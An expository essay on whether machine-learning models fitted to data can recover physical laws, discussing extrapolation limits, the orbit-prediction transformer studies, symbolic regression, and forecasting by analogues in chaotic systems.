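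Newton's law also has a limited range, but a far wider one. For a planet moving at speed v, the corrections from Einstein's theory are roughly of size (v/c)², where c is the speed of light. For the Earth, that is about one part in a hundred million. Physicists could calculate this only once they had Einstein's theory, more than two centuries after Newton's law, so a law's limits need not be known when it is proposed. Manin describes physicists finding these limits by comparing a law's predictions with observations and putting up "border signs" where the two disagree.

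### What universal approximation promises

Neural networks can imitate almost any formula, and people sometimes cite the universal approximation theorem as a reason to think they can learn any law. Mathematicians proved the best-known versions around 1989. Take any continuous function f on a closed, bounded region K, and any margin of error ε, however small. Then some network N, with a single layer of units between input and output, satisfies

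|N(x) − f(x)| < ε for every x in K

So some network matches 1/r² to one part in a billion between r = 1 and r = 2, but the theorem puts no limit on what that network does at r = 10. It also doesn't give the number of units needed or guarantee that training will find the right weights from a finite set of measurements. Polynomials have had the same guarantee since 1885, and the eleven-point curve shows how little that guarantee helps outside the region it covers.

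Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025), in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, worked out how some networks behave far outside their training range. Each unit in these networks applies an S-shaped function that levels off for large inputs. As the units level off, the network's output approaches a constant exponentially fast. For gravity, a constant would be less absurd than the quadratic, but nothing in the training would make that constant zero.

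Dakhmouche and Gorji also tried to remedy this with a network that combines several smaller networks of different depths. Trained on part of a sine curve and tested on the continuation, it reduced the average squared error from 1.17 to 0.08. Their standard network did better on one of the four test functions, an S-shaped curve that levels off as the network's output does. On real electricity data, the combined network helped over short stretches, but its advantage almost vanished over the longest. Each design suits functions that continue beyond the training data in the same way as its own output. They accept that extrapolation, like all learning from data, needs some further assumption.

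### Ten justices and a hockey team

Norvig's handshake example, in which the formula n(n − 1)/2 covers a tenth justice and the table doesn't, seems to show that a formula solves this problem. But other formulas agree with the table as well. One is

n(n − 1)/2 + n(n − 1)(n − 2)…(n − 9)

The added product is zero for every n from 0 to 9. For ten justices, this formula gives 3,628,845 handshakes instead of 45.

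We trust 45 because of the reasoning behind the shorter formula. Each of the n justices shakes n − 1 hands, but n × (n − 1) counts every handshake twice, so we halve it. Norvig points out that the same reasoning helps with the end of a hockey game, when players shake hands only with the other team. Two teams of n players exchange n × n handshakes, which neither the table nor the formula gives. Norvig counts the table and the formula as the same theory, but a stricter definition of "theory" would also include the reasoning, which the table leaves out.

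Reutlinger, Schurz and colleagues (2024) report that philosophers have traditionally taken physical laws to be true universal statements that support counterfactual claims, meaning claims about what would happen if things were different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws of Nature* discusses the statement that all uranium spheres are less than a mile across. The same is true of gold spheres, as far as anyone knows. But a mile-wide sphere of uranium would explode long before anyone finished it, while gold spheres are small only because nobody has collected enough gold. A model fitted to the size of every sphere on record would fit both facts equally well, but it would give no basis for deciding which would still hold if someone tried to build a larger sphere.

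*Accelerating scientific discovery with the common task framework* (2025) notes that the great successes of machine learning, such as speech recognition, come from predicting cases that fall between known ones. A physical law can also predict cases beyond the known ones, which is why people could use the law of gravitation to plan a Moon landing before anyone had made one.

### Where the support comes from

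Pizzochero and Ratti (2026), in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, approach the problem using the older distinction between accommodation and prediction. A theory accommodates observations that scientists built it to fit, and predicts observations that they did not build it to fit. Many philosophers think that successful predictions are stronger evidence for a theory than successful accommodations.

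Pizzochero and Ratti trained a network to detect cancer in images of lymph node tissue from one Dutch hospital. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, it scored 0.98 on new slides from that hospital and 0.94 on slides from a second one, which stained its tissue differently. They count the first result as pure accommodation because the new slides contained the same patterns as the training images, and the second as only partly accommodation. To estimate how much, they measured how far each image from the second hospital lay from its ten nearest training images in the network's internal representation, on a scale from 0 to 1. The median distance was 0.11 for images the network classified correctly and 0.19 for those it got wrong. The network's confidence also fell as the distance grew. The distance is a crude measure, but the results suggest that the network mostly succeeded where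 new images resembled the training images.

Einstein's general relativity correctly predicted that the Sun bends starlight, but like a neural network, it relied on patterns in data that already existed. Pizzochero and Ratti argue that Einstein also chose the theory to satisfy principles that didn't come from those data. One was the equivalence principle, which says that an observer in a small closed room can't distinguish gravity from acceleration. A neural network's constraints, by contrast, are generic and have little to do with the subject being studied.

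Their answer is right but incomplete, because the equivalence principle also had evidence of its own. Experimenters had shown with great precision that different materials fall at the same rate. So when Einstein's theory was applied to starlight, it already had support from experiments that didn't involve starlight. The analyst who fits a quadratic to three measurements of gravity has no comparable evidence for it.

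### Brevity

In *Epistemology as Information Theory*, the mathematician Gregory Chaitin credits Leibniz with the idea that a law is not a law if it can be arbitrarily complicated. For any set of points, some formula fits, so finding one is significant only if the formula is short.

Kolmogorov complexity makes "short" precise by defining the complexity of a string of digits as the length of the shortest program that prints it. The digits of π go on forever, but a short program produces them all. Manin compares scientific laws to short programs and observations to their inputs. Newton's laws fit on one line, but astronomers must supply the positions and speeds of the planets at some starting moment. The central formula of the Standard Model, the theory of elementary particles, fills more than a page of Manin's appendix, but it is still tiny compared with the data from particle colliders.

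The quadratic for gravity is short too, with only three fitted numbers, but it covers only the stretch from r = 1 to r = 2. A second quadratic, through the values at 2, 3 and 4, covers the next stretch equally well, and a third continues to 8. Reaching r = 1,024 takes ten quadratics and thirty numbers, or 110 numbers with eleven-point polynomials. Newton's law stays the same length whatever the range or accuracy required. Each quadratic gives a quarter of the previous one's pull at twice the distance, and an analyst who noticed this would be close to the law.

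The physicist Ernst Mach thought that such economy was the purpose of laws. His example was Snell's law, sin α / sin β = n, which replaces countless observations of light bending as it passes from one material into another. The light arrives at angle α and continues at angle β, and n depends on the two materials. Chibbaro and Vulpiani (2017), in *Compressibility, laws of nature, initial conditions and complexity*, object that a law doesn't compress the data as a whole. If the experimenter picks the angles α at random, no program can shorten the list of them, and the law only removes the need to list the angles β as well.

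Chibbaro and Vulpiani show that a very short law can produce data that nobody can compress. One such law doubles a number between 0 and 1, drops the whole-number part and repeats. In binary, each step deletes the first digit after the point, so the results are as irregular as the starting number's digits, and for almost every starting number those digits have no pattern. Someone who judged a law by how much it shortened the records would miss this one. Chibbaro and Vulpiani partly accept the philosopher James McAllister's view that a law compresses one regularity, which a scientist picks out of the data, and leaves the rest as noise. But the scientist must then know what counts as noise, which they think depends on studying the phenomenon at the right scale.

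A short formula can also mislead. In the eighteenth century, astronomers noticed that the planets' distances from the Sun, in units of the Earth's distance, were close to 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ, starting with n = 0 for Venus. The formula gave 19.6 for Uranus, which William Herschel discovered in 1781 and whose true distance is 19.2. For Neptune it gave 38.8, but the true distance is 30.1.

### One law for apples and planets

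Chibbaro and Vulpiani note that Newton's theory predicted Neptune before anyone knew of the planet. Unlike the formula for distances, the theory had support from many phenomena besides the spacing of the planets. An apple falls 4.9 metres in its first second. The Moon is 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as the apple, so by the inverse-square law it should fall 1/3,600 as far, or 1.4 millimetres, and its orbit does bend away from a straight line by that much each second. Norvig likewise admires F = ma because people can easily see how to apply it to falling objects, then orbits, then spacecraft.

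Ptolemy's astronomy fitted the observed motions of the planets well but did not unify them. He had each planet move on a small circle whose centre moved along a larger one, and took the sizes and speeds of the circles from observation. Manin remarks that modern mathematicians have returned to this idea in the Fourier series, which builds complicated motions out of simple rotations. Enough circles can imitate practically any smooth repeating path, so a good fit does little to explain why planets follow the paths they do. A newly discovered planet would also need its own set of circles, whereas in Newton's theory it obeys the same law as the others, with the same gravitational constant G.

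*Laws of Nature* describes a tradition, from Mill to the philosopher David Lewis, that defines laws as belonging to the true systems of statements that best balance simplicity and strength. A list of every fact is strong but not simple, and "2 + 2 = 4" is simple but weak. This definition does not exclude a formula found by a computer. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) argues that today's predictive models remain descriptive because they were not designed to discover reusable variables and mechanisms. Different methods might overcome this limit.

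### Whether there are simple laws to find

Lewis's definition requires the laws to be true, but the philosopher Nancy Cartwright thinks that even the best ones aren't. In *Do the Laws of Physics State the Facts?* she argues that there is a trade-off between truth and explanatory power. Her first example is Newton's law of gravitation, which, read literally, implies that two electrons attract each other. They actually fly apart, because their electric repulsion is about 10⁴² times as strong as their gravity. Adding "when no other force acts" makes the law true, but then it describes very little, since some other force nearly always acts. Laws with such a proviso hold only *ceteris paribus*, other things being equal. Cartwright sees no reason to think that the principles that best organise phenomena will be true.

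Earman, Roberts and Smith, in *Ceteris Paribus Lost*, reply that physics contains no genuine examples of laws that hold only other things being equal. A natural defence of Newton's law is that it gives only the gravitational part of the force, and that physicists add the electric part from another law to get the total. Whether the law holds only other things being equal or gives one part of the total force, physicists can combine gravity with other forces in arrangements that nobody has tried. A model fitted to the total force between electrons doesn't separate out the gravitational part, so physicists can't apply that part to planets.

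There may be no short laws outside physics, and Norvig suspects this is true of biology and society. His essay on Chomsky defends statistical models of language against the linguist's charge that they give no insight. In it, he tests a spelling rule on a trillion words of English. "I before E" was right 79 percent of the time, and adding "except after C" lowered this to 75 percent because of words such as "science" and "species". A large table of letter sequences could be far more accurate but would offer little insight. Norvig thinks insight would need a model that includes the sounds of words and the languages they came from, which would be a theory, but a long one.

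The mathematician Alexandre Borovik suggests a reason for this in biology. In *A mathematician's view of the unreasonable ineffectiveness of mathematics in biology* (2021), he argues that evolution usually arrives at a solution that is good enough for survival, one of a vast number that might have worked as well. There may be no short description that distinguishes this solution from the others, and only its history may explain why it arose.

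Messy behaviour can still have simple averages. In a turbulent fluid, large eddies break into smaller ones until friction turns their motion into heat. Kolmogorov, after whom the complexity measure is named, assumed that this happens in the same way at every size, so that the energy E at a given scale depends only on the flow of energy ε and the wave number k, which is larger for smaller eddies. The units then allow only one formula:

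E(k) = C ε^(2/3) k^(−5/3)

Here C is a number without units, usually close to 1. The formula agrees with measurements in the oceans, the Sun and machines. But Borovik quotes the turbulence expert Alexandre Chorin, who says it often appears in problems where Kolmogorov's assumptions clearly fail. Physicists rely on this law in new cases without an agreed explanation of why it works.

### The objection that survives

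Physical laws only approximate nature, so fitted models cannot be dismissed merely for approximating the laws. But a formula that is accurate in one range of conditions may be inaccurate in another, however large the data set, so anyone who extends it beyond its data needs some further reason to trust it. General relativity rested on principles with independent evidence, Newton's law accounted for both the falling apple and the Moon's orbit, and Kolmogorov's formula has at least a long record of success in new settings. Where no such support exists, as may often happen in biology, a fitted model could be the best anyone can do, but its users should expect it to fail when conditions change.

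This objection is about what supports a formula, so it applies whether a person or a computer found the formula. Kepler's rule for the planets' periods was only a fit until Newton's theory gave it wider support. If a computer found 1/r² in a set of measurements, physicists could test it against the Moon's motion, as Newton did.

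## Whether trained models have recovered physical laws

It is easiest to check whether a fitted model has found a law when the data come from a simulation, because the researchers wrote the law themselves. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) used simulated gravity in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* Kepler could predict where a planet would be, while Newton could also calculate the force on it and apply the same law elsewhere. The study tested whether a network that predicts as well as Kepler also learns a force law that it can apply elsewhere.

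Researchers say a network has acquired a world model when it internally represents the states and rules that generate the data. A network without one may still accurately predict how the data continue.

### Ten million solar systems

Vafa and colleagues simulated ten million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. They varied the masses and based the orbits' shapes on those of known planets around other stars. The simulations included only the star's gravity and left out the planets' pull on one another, which is tiny. They recorded each system as a sequence of positions, spaced either a week or six months apart.

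The network was a 109-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots. A transformer predicts the next item in a sequence from the items before it. These items usually come from a fixed list, such as the words of a language, so the team divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a word.

The network did very well by the usual test of generalisation. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in the positions of planets in new solar systems. One step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than if it had assumed that the planet stays where it is.

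### The inductive bias probe

Accurate predictions don't show that the network learned Newtonian mechanics, because fitting an ellipse to the earlier positions could predict just as well. Vafa and colleagues therefore looked at how the network learns new tasks. The no-free-lunch theorem implies that nothing can extrapolate from a few examples without an inductive bias, so the way a network extrapolates is evidence of its bias. If it has learned Newtonian mechanics, it should treat two planets in the same Newtonian state alike.

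For one planet and its star, that state consists of their two masses, their relative position and their relative velocity. On a flat plane this makes six numbers. The team's test, which they call an inductive bias probe, works like this:

1. Invent a quantity that is a weighted sum of the six numbers, with randomly chosen weights.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 examples of this quantity. (Fine-tuning means training an already trained network a little further on a new task.)
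3. Use the copy to estimate the quantity for orbits that came without a value.
4. Repeat with new quantities until there are 100 copies.
5. For each pair of orbits a and b, calculate how differently the copies treat them.

The measure in the last step is

D(a, b) = average over all copies k of [mₖ(a) − mₖ(b)]²

where mₖ(a) is the estimate that copy k gives for orbit a. Vafa and colleagues then calculated D for an "oracle", a simple model that receives the six numbers directly. If the network extrapolated from the Newtonian state, its D would be small for the same pairs as the oracle's.

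The copies often gave similar estimates for planets in very different states and different estimates for planets in nearly the same state.

The comparison slightly favors the oracle, because it gets the six numbers ready-made and each invented quantity is a simple sum of them. A network that stored the state in a more complicated form might need more than 100 examples to use it. But a physicist who knows the law can do a lot with a few measurements, and the probe is meant to detect that ability.

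### Five laws of gravity

Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the network to predict the gravitational force on the planets of our solar system, giving it the true force at 1 percent of the points. Its predictions for the other points were poor.

They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of other systems, and made the task easier by including two points from every system in the test. Within a system the masses don't change, so the network only had to work out the effect of distance. To see what rule its answers followed, the team used symbolic regression, a search for a short explicit formula that fits the data. They ran the search on five random samples of the network's answers, which they call galaxies:

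| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| Galaxy 1 | [sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] × 1 / (1/r + m₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Here m₁ is the planet's mass, m₂ is the star's mass, and r is the distance between them. Three of the five formulas don't contain the distance. The second is practically a constant, because the simulated planets have at most a thousandth of the Sun's mass, so 2.19 m₁ is always close to zero. Apart from its erratic first factor, the formula for Galaxy 1 makes gravity stronger at greater distances and weaker for heavier stars. The same search produced Newton's law all five times when applied to the answers of an oracle with access to the state.

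Vafa and colleagues may go too far in concluding that the network behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. All five samples came from the answers of one fine-tuned network, and if those answers follow no short formula, the search will return whichever formula happens to fit each sample best. The formulas are good evidence that the network's answers don't obey the inverse-square law, but only weak evidence that the answers follow a different law in each sample.

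The team gave a smaller version of the task to three language models of the time, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They supplied a planet's path and the force at ten points, without labeling the forces as such. Most of the answers were poor, although Newton's law surely appeared many times in the models' training data.

### Boards with the same legal moves

Orbits have infinitely many states, so Vafa and colleagues also used two worlds in which they could check directly whether two sequences lead to the same state. In one, a walker on a line of up to five squares steps left, steps right or stays put. The other is the board game Othello, where the state is the position of all the pieces. They trained several kinds of network on sequences of moves, and nearly every move the networks predicted was legal.

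The probe again gave a different result. Its first score measures how consistently a network gives the same answer for sequences that lead to the same state, and its second measures how well the network distinguishes sequences that lead to different states. On both, 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. For the walker, the scores were high when the line had two squares and fell as it grew longer. With five squares, the transformer scored 0.48 on the first and 0.68 on the second.

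In Othello the transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62, while an untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84. Training on twenty million games had therefore made the transformer worse at telling boards apart. The team found that the likely reason was the training task. Two different boards can allow the same next moves, so a network can predict moves correctly without distinguishing between them. The networks did confuse such boards more often than others. When the team fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board that allowed the same next moves as the correct one.

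The team got a result more favourable to the networks when they fine-tuned each one to classify whether black or white had more pieces on the board. The transformer not previously trained reached 75 percent accuracy, and the one trained on games reached 96 percent. Predicting moves had evidently taught the latter a good deal about the board, even if the probe scores hardly show it.

### Bins, noise and history

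Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Kepler to Newton* that the model failed to recover the law of gravity because of the experiment's design. They identified three problems with the design and removed them one at a time.

The first was the bins. A transformer starts training with a random list of numbers for every word, in this case 768 numbers for each of the 7,000 bins. Bins 3,500 and 3,501 are neighbours in space, but their starting numbers are no more related than those of any other two bins, and the network has to learn from the data that they are close. Liu and colleagues examined the network that Vafa's team had released and found that it had only partly learned this. The best linear formula for predicting a bin's position from its 768 numbers accounted for 86 percent of the variation. When they plotted a circular orbit using the predicted positions, it appeared as four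 fuzzy clouds. A network that represents position this poorly can hardly calculate a distance or its inverse square.

Fewer bins help, but they make the predictions coarser. The alternative is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa's team had found that this worked less well than bins, and Liu and colleagues traced that to accumulating errors. A network that predicts many steps ahead uses its own predictions as input, so small errors build up, and the simulated planet may end up in the sun or fly off to infinity. Bins limit these errors by rounding every prediction to one of a fixed set of positions. Liu and colleagues instead added random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to handle slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, plain coordinates gave better predictions than bins at every data set size they tried.

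The network still didn't learn Newton's law. The third problem was the length of the history it could see. With a history of 100 positions it had learned Kepler's method, which is to fit an ellipse to the past and follow it. When Liu and colleagues reduced the history to two positions, it switched to something like Newton's. They checked this by looking for linear formulas that read various quantities from the network's internal activity. The table gives the approximate share of the variation that the best formulas accounted for:

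| Quantity | History of 2 positions | History of 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Gravitational force | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| Size and shape of the ellipse | 0.9 | 0.998 |

The effect of a short history follows from the mathematics of motion. For a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ now + (now − before) + acceleration × Δt²

The first two terms continue the planet's path in a straight line, and the rest is how far gravity bends the path. In the simulation's units, with Δt = 0.2, a planet at distance 1 from the sun falls about 0.04 below the straight line in each step, and a planet at distance 2 about 0.01. A network that sees only two positions can't fit an ellipse to them, so it can predict well only by calculating this fall, which is the inverse-square law times a constant.

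### Who found the law?

Liu and colleagues' experiment supports the view that statistical learning can arrive at laws. They trained an ordinary transformer only to reduce prediction errors, without giving it a formula for gravity or the concept of force. They did build in the assumption that the near future depends on the recent past and not on a long history, but this is far weaker than a law of gravitation, and physicists assume it about almost everything. Liu and colleagues say that the built-in biases don't need to contain much information about the law, but that the network can't learn it without them.

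A sceptic can answer that the researchers made the decisive choice themselves. They used a history of two positions because they already knew that Newton's equation relates the next position to the last two. The usual practice of choosing the model that predicts best on held-out data would have led them to the network with the long history, which used Kepler's method, instead of the one that used Newton's. The long-history network predicted better, especially far ahead, because fitting an ellipse to many positions averages out their errors, whereas a calculation from the last two is affected by every error in them.

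The choice also depended on a simplification in Liu and colleagues' simulation, where every sun has the same mass, so the network could treat it as a constant. In the original experiment the stars' masses differed by up to a factor of ten, and the network had to infer them from the planets' motion. Someone has to know that this takes three positions, because two aren't enough to calculate the acceleration, and from it the star's mass.

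Both readings seem right, because they address different questions. The experiment shows that a general-purpose network fitted to data can represent a law of force. It does not support Anderson's claim that science can do without theory, since which of two accurate models the network became depended on a theoretical idea about motion. It is still unclear whether a researcher could have found the right length of history without knowing the law. A researcher might choose a short history because it is simpler, and then notice that the resulting network works in more situations. Liu and colleagues expect this advantage in unfamiliar conditions, but call it speculation.

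### A dispute about the test

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, suspect that fine-tuning destroyed the knowledge that Vafa and colleagues were looking for. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the trained network unchanged, and looked for a single linear formula that predicts the force from the network's internal activity. On 50 test sets from outside the training conditions, the formula's predictions correlated with the true forces at 0.91. The same kind of formula applied to the raw positions reached only 0.45, so much of the accuracy came from the network's processing of those positions. After the whole network was fine-tuned, its own force predictions correlated with the true forces at about 0.05, and it had lost some of its information about the planets' speeds and distances.

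They attribute the loss to narrow data, because every star in the fine-tuning set had the same mass. This can't be the whole explanation, because the network also failed on the thousands of systems behind the five strange formulas, where the stars varied in mass.

Internò and colleagues also say they recovered the inverse-square law. Their formula, however, adds 1/r² to another term that depends on the distance and the star's mass, while Newton's law multiplies the two masses and divides by r². The readings were also off by about 25 percent on average. The result is a rough approximation of the law, consistent with the 0.9 that Liu and colleagues found for networks with a long history.

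Their stronger point is that fine-tuning can mislead in both directions. None of their networks had learned to predict a simulated supernova well, and readings from the unchanged networks had a correlation of 0.2 or less with the true energy. Fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71 because the network learned the answer during the test.

The two teams are measuring different things. Many quantities may be readable from a network's activity, but as Vafa and colleagues had pointed out, that doesn't show which ones the network uses. The force could be roughly read from the orbit network's activity, but the network didn't use it when learning something new, whereas a physicist who knows the law of gravitation would.

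### Programs that write formulas

None of these networks produces an equation. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they found the force only because they knew what to look for. Vafa's team used symbolic regression to describe their network's outputs, but researchers can also use it to search for laws directly in measurements.

Symbolic regression searches for the form of an equation as well as its parameters, whereas ordinary regression only adjusts the parameters of a fixed form. It builds formulas by combining elements such as addition, multiplication, powers and sines. In a common method modeled on evolution, a program generates random formulas, scores each for accuracy and brevity, then mutates the best ones and swaps parts between them over many generations.

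The idea of using computers to find physical laws in data is nearly as old as artificial intelligence. *An algorithm for discovering Lagrangians automatically from data* (2015) recounts that Pat Langley's program BACON rediscovered the ideal gas law, Ohm's law and Coulomb's law from experimental data. In 2009 Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson published a widely noticed paper in *Science* about a program that searched recordings of moving objects, including a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from another), for quantities that stay constant. They wrote that it had found energy laws, among others, "without any prior knowledge about physics".

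Hillar and Sommer (2012), in *Comment on the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"*, dispute this. Their objection concerns the score by which the program ranked formulas. For a weight on a spring with displacement x and velocity v, a quantity f(x, v) stays constant if

v × ∂f/∂x + (acceleration) × ∂f/∂v = 0

where ∂f/∂x is the rate at which f changes with x alone, and ∂f/∂v the rate at which it changes with v alone. The energy satisfies this condition. With a single moving part, the condition is only the definition of "constant", so a program that looks for it assumes that something is conserved but not what. With several moving parts, energy can pass from one to another, and a condition on one pair of variables at a time says more than that. Hillar and Sommer show that it then follows from Hamilton's equations, a general form of the laws of motion. In their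 view, the score already contained the physics that the program was supposed to discover.

Hillar and Sommer had to reconstruct the score that Schmidt and Lipson's program used to rank formulas, because they prove that the version in the published supplement gives every formula the same value in any system with more than one moving part. Their reconstruction also explains why the program found the double pendulum's energy but not its Lagrangian, a related function from which physicists derive equations of motion. *Science* rejected their comment, but the mathematics is short and looks right. They also proposed another score that explicitly uses Hamilton's equations. On Schmidt and Lipson's own recordings of an oscillating weight, it picked out ½v² + 3x², which has the right form for the energy.

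Researchers have mostly been open about the physics they build into later systems. AI Feynman, which Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark presented in 2020 as a "physics-inspired" method, combines an automatic search with rules. In 2023 Pablo Lemos and colleagues recovered the law of gravitation from the orbits of the solar system. Their network's design already included Newton's laws of motion, so it only had to learn the force. They then used symbolic regression to turn the learned force into a formula. Vafa and colleagues cite this approach as a promising way to improve networks like their own.

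Bartlett, Desmond and colleagues (2025), in *Introduction to the Special Issue on Symbolic Regression in the Physical Sciences*, recommend such help for symbolic regression in general. A program can reject formulas that add metres to seconds, violate a known symmetry or give absurd results in extreme conditions. This makes the search faster and the results more plausible. Without these checks, the program may return a formula that fits the data well but has no physical meaning, as the search through the network's forces did.

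Xia and Zhang (2026), in *Data-driven Progressive Discovery of Physical Laws*, think that many meaningless formulas come from trying to find a law in one step. Their program builds the law from smaller relations, each with a physical meaning. It gets from Kepler's third law to the law of gravitation this way, much as physicists did. They also used it to improve existing formulas for turbulent convection, the flow of liquids in pipes and the effect of lasers on metal.

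### Has a program found a new law?

Rediscovering a known law shows that a method can work, but it is an easier test than finding a new one, because the researchers know which variables to supply and when to stop. Vafa's team gave their search program the two masses and the distance between them. Newton had to work out for himself that mass matters to gravity, and this was a large part of his achievement. *From Observation to Insight* identifies the choice of variables as an unsolved problem for equation discovery, and finds that the field has succeeded mainly with isolated systems whose equations were already known.

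Bartlett and colleagues don't expect symbolic regression to produce a successor to quantum mechanics or general relativity. They think it has better prospects where many simple parts interact and nobody can derive the overall behaviour from the parts, as in galaxy formation or the properties of unusual materials.

*Learning force laws in many-body systems* (Yu, Abdelaleem and colleagues, 2023) belongs to this category and is based on a laboratory experiment with dusty plasma, an electrically charged gas with tiny solid particles floating in it. The particles repel one another, but each also leaves a wake of ions beneath it that attracts others. The force of particle A on particle B can therefore differ from the force of B on A, which seems to contradict Newton's third law unless the gas is also counted. Physicists had approximate formulas for simple cases but no compact law for the rest.

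The team filmed between 9 and 18 particles in three dimensions and fitted three neural networks together, one for the force between two particles, one for the force from the surroundings and one for the drag of the gas. Under Newton's second law, the sum of the three had to match each particle's acceleration. The model accounted for more than 99 percent of the variation in parts of the recordings that were not used for fitting.

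That figure alone wouldn't show that the model had divided the total correctly among the three forces. So the team calculated each particle's mass twice, once from the drag and once from the force between particles, and the results agreed. They then fitted the forces the network had learned to a textbook formula that includes a screening length, the distance over which the plasma weakens the repulsion between charges. Physicists usually assume that this length depends only on the plasma, but it was greater for larger particles. The simplest theory predicts that a particle's charge grows as its mass to the power 1/3. The team found powers between 0.30 and 0.80, which rose with the gas pressure.

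This was new physics, and the researchers would have had trouble finding it without machine learning. But the networks represent the force without giving an equation for it. The new regularities appeared when people fitted a known formula to the networks' output, so the machine didn't quite discover a law. The check on the masses was also internal, and confirmation by other laboratories would be stronger. The result supports the modest version of Anderson's thesis, although Yu and colleagues had to build in a good deal of physics to get it.

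The mathematical proofs that AI systems produced in 2026 are deductions, so they are machine-made theory rather than correlation. In a related example, Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI just found new solutions for magnetic fields in fusion reactors* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon helped overturn a 59-year-old conjecture about magnetic fields in fusion.

### Systems meant to form theories

*From Observation to Insight* concludes from Vafa's orbits that researchers can't count on finding an explanation inside a network trained only to predict, so they should make explanation one of the goals of training. It proposes a "mechanistic world model" that learns a library of reusable mechanisms. Each mechanism would be a rule for certain kinds of variables, such as a position and a mass, and the system would explain a new situation by choosing mechanisms and connecting them. A network with one rule for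 gravity could apply it to a new solar system without learning it again. The system would also propose experiments to decide between rival explanations.

*Learning to Theorize the World from Observation* (Baek, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a small system with a similar aim, the Neural Theorizer. The paper uses "theory" loosely, to mean a short program that turns one observation into another. The system receives pairs of observations from before and after a change. It must represent each change as a series of operations from a limited set, which it learns itself. A penalty on long programs favors reusable operations.

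The main test is whether an explanation transfers. The system works out a program to explain one pair of observations, then applies it to a different starting point. In one experiment, an object moved up, down, left or right on a grid, and the training data contained a third of the possible combinations of one to three moves. The explanations transferred correctly 93 percent of the time on new combinations and 85 percent of the time on longer series of up to eight moves. Systems that represented the whole change as a single unit scored zero on both. One of them could often reproduce the change it had just seen, but its explanation did not work from any other starting point.

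Arithmetic was harder. The system was given pairs such as 73 and 273,750 and had to find the multiplications by 2, 3, 5 or 7 that lead from one to the other, here 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 3 × 2. On chains longer than those in training, it succeeded about 2 percent of the time. When it could try many candidate programs and choose among them, it succeeded 52 to 71 percent of the time, depending on how many combinations the training data included. It had apparently learned the right operations but had trouble putting them in order.

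Baek and colleagues call this a proof of concept. All their tests are artificial, and they say the operations are not guaranteed to match real causes. The tests also suit the system, because a few reusable operations generated every example. Its designers could rely on that, just as Liu and colleagues could rely on two positions being enough. Such an assumption proved correct for planetary orbits, but nobody yet knows whether a short list of operations exists for a subject like ecology or economics.

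## Whether past data can replace equations in forecasting

A forecaster who doesn't know a system's laws can still look up what happened the last time the system was in a similar state. Physicists who reject Anderson's essay often start from this method, because its limits seem to show why data alone aren't enough. Their mathematics is sound, but since 2025 weather services have issued forecasts from models trained on past weather, and on most measures these are more accurate than forecasts from the equations of physics.

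### Forecasting by analogues

The method of analogues has three steps:

1. Record the state of the system at regular intervals, as x(1), x(2) and so on up to the present state x(M).
2. Search the record for an earlier state x(k) that differs from x(M) by no more than a small distance ε.
3. Forecast that whatever followed x(k) will happen again, so that x(M + T) ≈ x(k + T).

Until the First World War, weather forecasters compared the day's map with similar maps they remembered, known as analogues, according to *The prediction of future from the past* (Cecconi, Cencini and colleagues, 2012). Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist and a founder of chaos theory, tested the idea systematically in 1969. He used five years of twice-daily maps showing the heights of three pressure levels at about 1,000 points across the Northern Hemisphere, according to *Probability distributions for analog-to-target distances*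 (Platzer, Yiou and colleagues, 2021). Lorenz found "numerous mediocre analogues but no truly good ones".

Hosni and Vulpiani (2017), in *Forecasting in Light of Big Data*, treat the method as the purest form of Anderson's proposal because it uses only past data. It still assumes that similar states are followed by similar states, and that the system will keep behaving as it has. The second assumption did not hold for the searches behind Google Flu Trends.

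### Growing errors

In a chaotic system, similar states do have similar sequels, but not for long. A small difference δ₀ between two states grows exponentially, so that after a time T it is about

δ₀ × e^(λT)

The number λ, the Lyapunov exponent, measures how fast errors grow. If the forecaster can tolerate an error of Δ, the forecast is useful until roughly

T = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ₀)

The length of a reliable forecast grows only logarithmically with the accuracy of the initial measurements. If errors grow tenfold every five days, someone who starts with a tenth of the tolerable error can forecast five days ahead, and someone who starts with a hundredth can forecast ten. Each further five days requires measurements ten times as accurate. This is equally true for a forecaster who has the exact equations, so it is no reason to prefer equations to data.

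### Kac's lemma

Finding a good analogue is harder. Henri Poincaré proved that a deterministic system confined to a limited range will eventually return close to almost any state it has been in. In 1947 Mark Kac showed that if the system spends a fraction P of its time in some region, the average wait between visits is 1/P observations. If it is there 1 percent of the time, for example, it returns once every 100 observations on average.

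The fraction P shrinks quickly as the number of dimensions grows, meaning the number of quantities that can vary independently. For a match within a tenth of the range, a system with one dimension is in the right place about a tenth of the time. With two dimensions both quantities have to match, which happens about a hundredth of the time. In general, if L is the range and D the number of dimensions, the record must contain about (L/ε)^D observations:

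| Dimensions | Observations needed | Time at one a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10³ | 17 hours |
| 5 | 10⁵ | 69 days |
| 10 | 10¹⁰ | 19,000 years |
| 20 | 10²⁰ | 2 × 10¹⁴ years |

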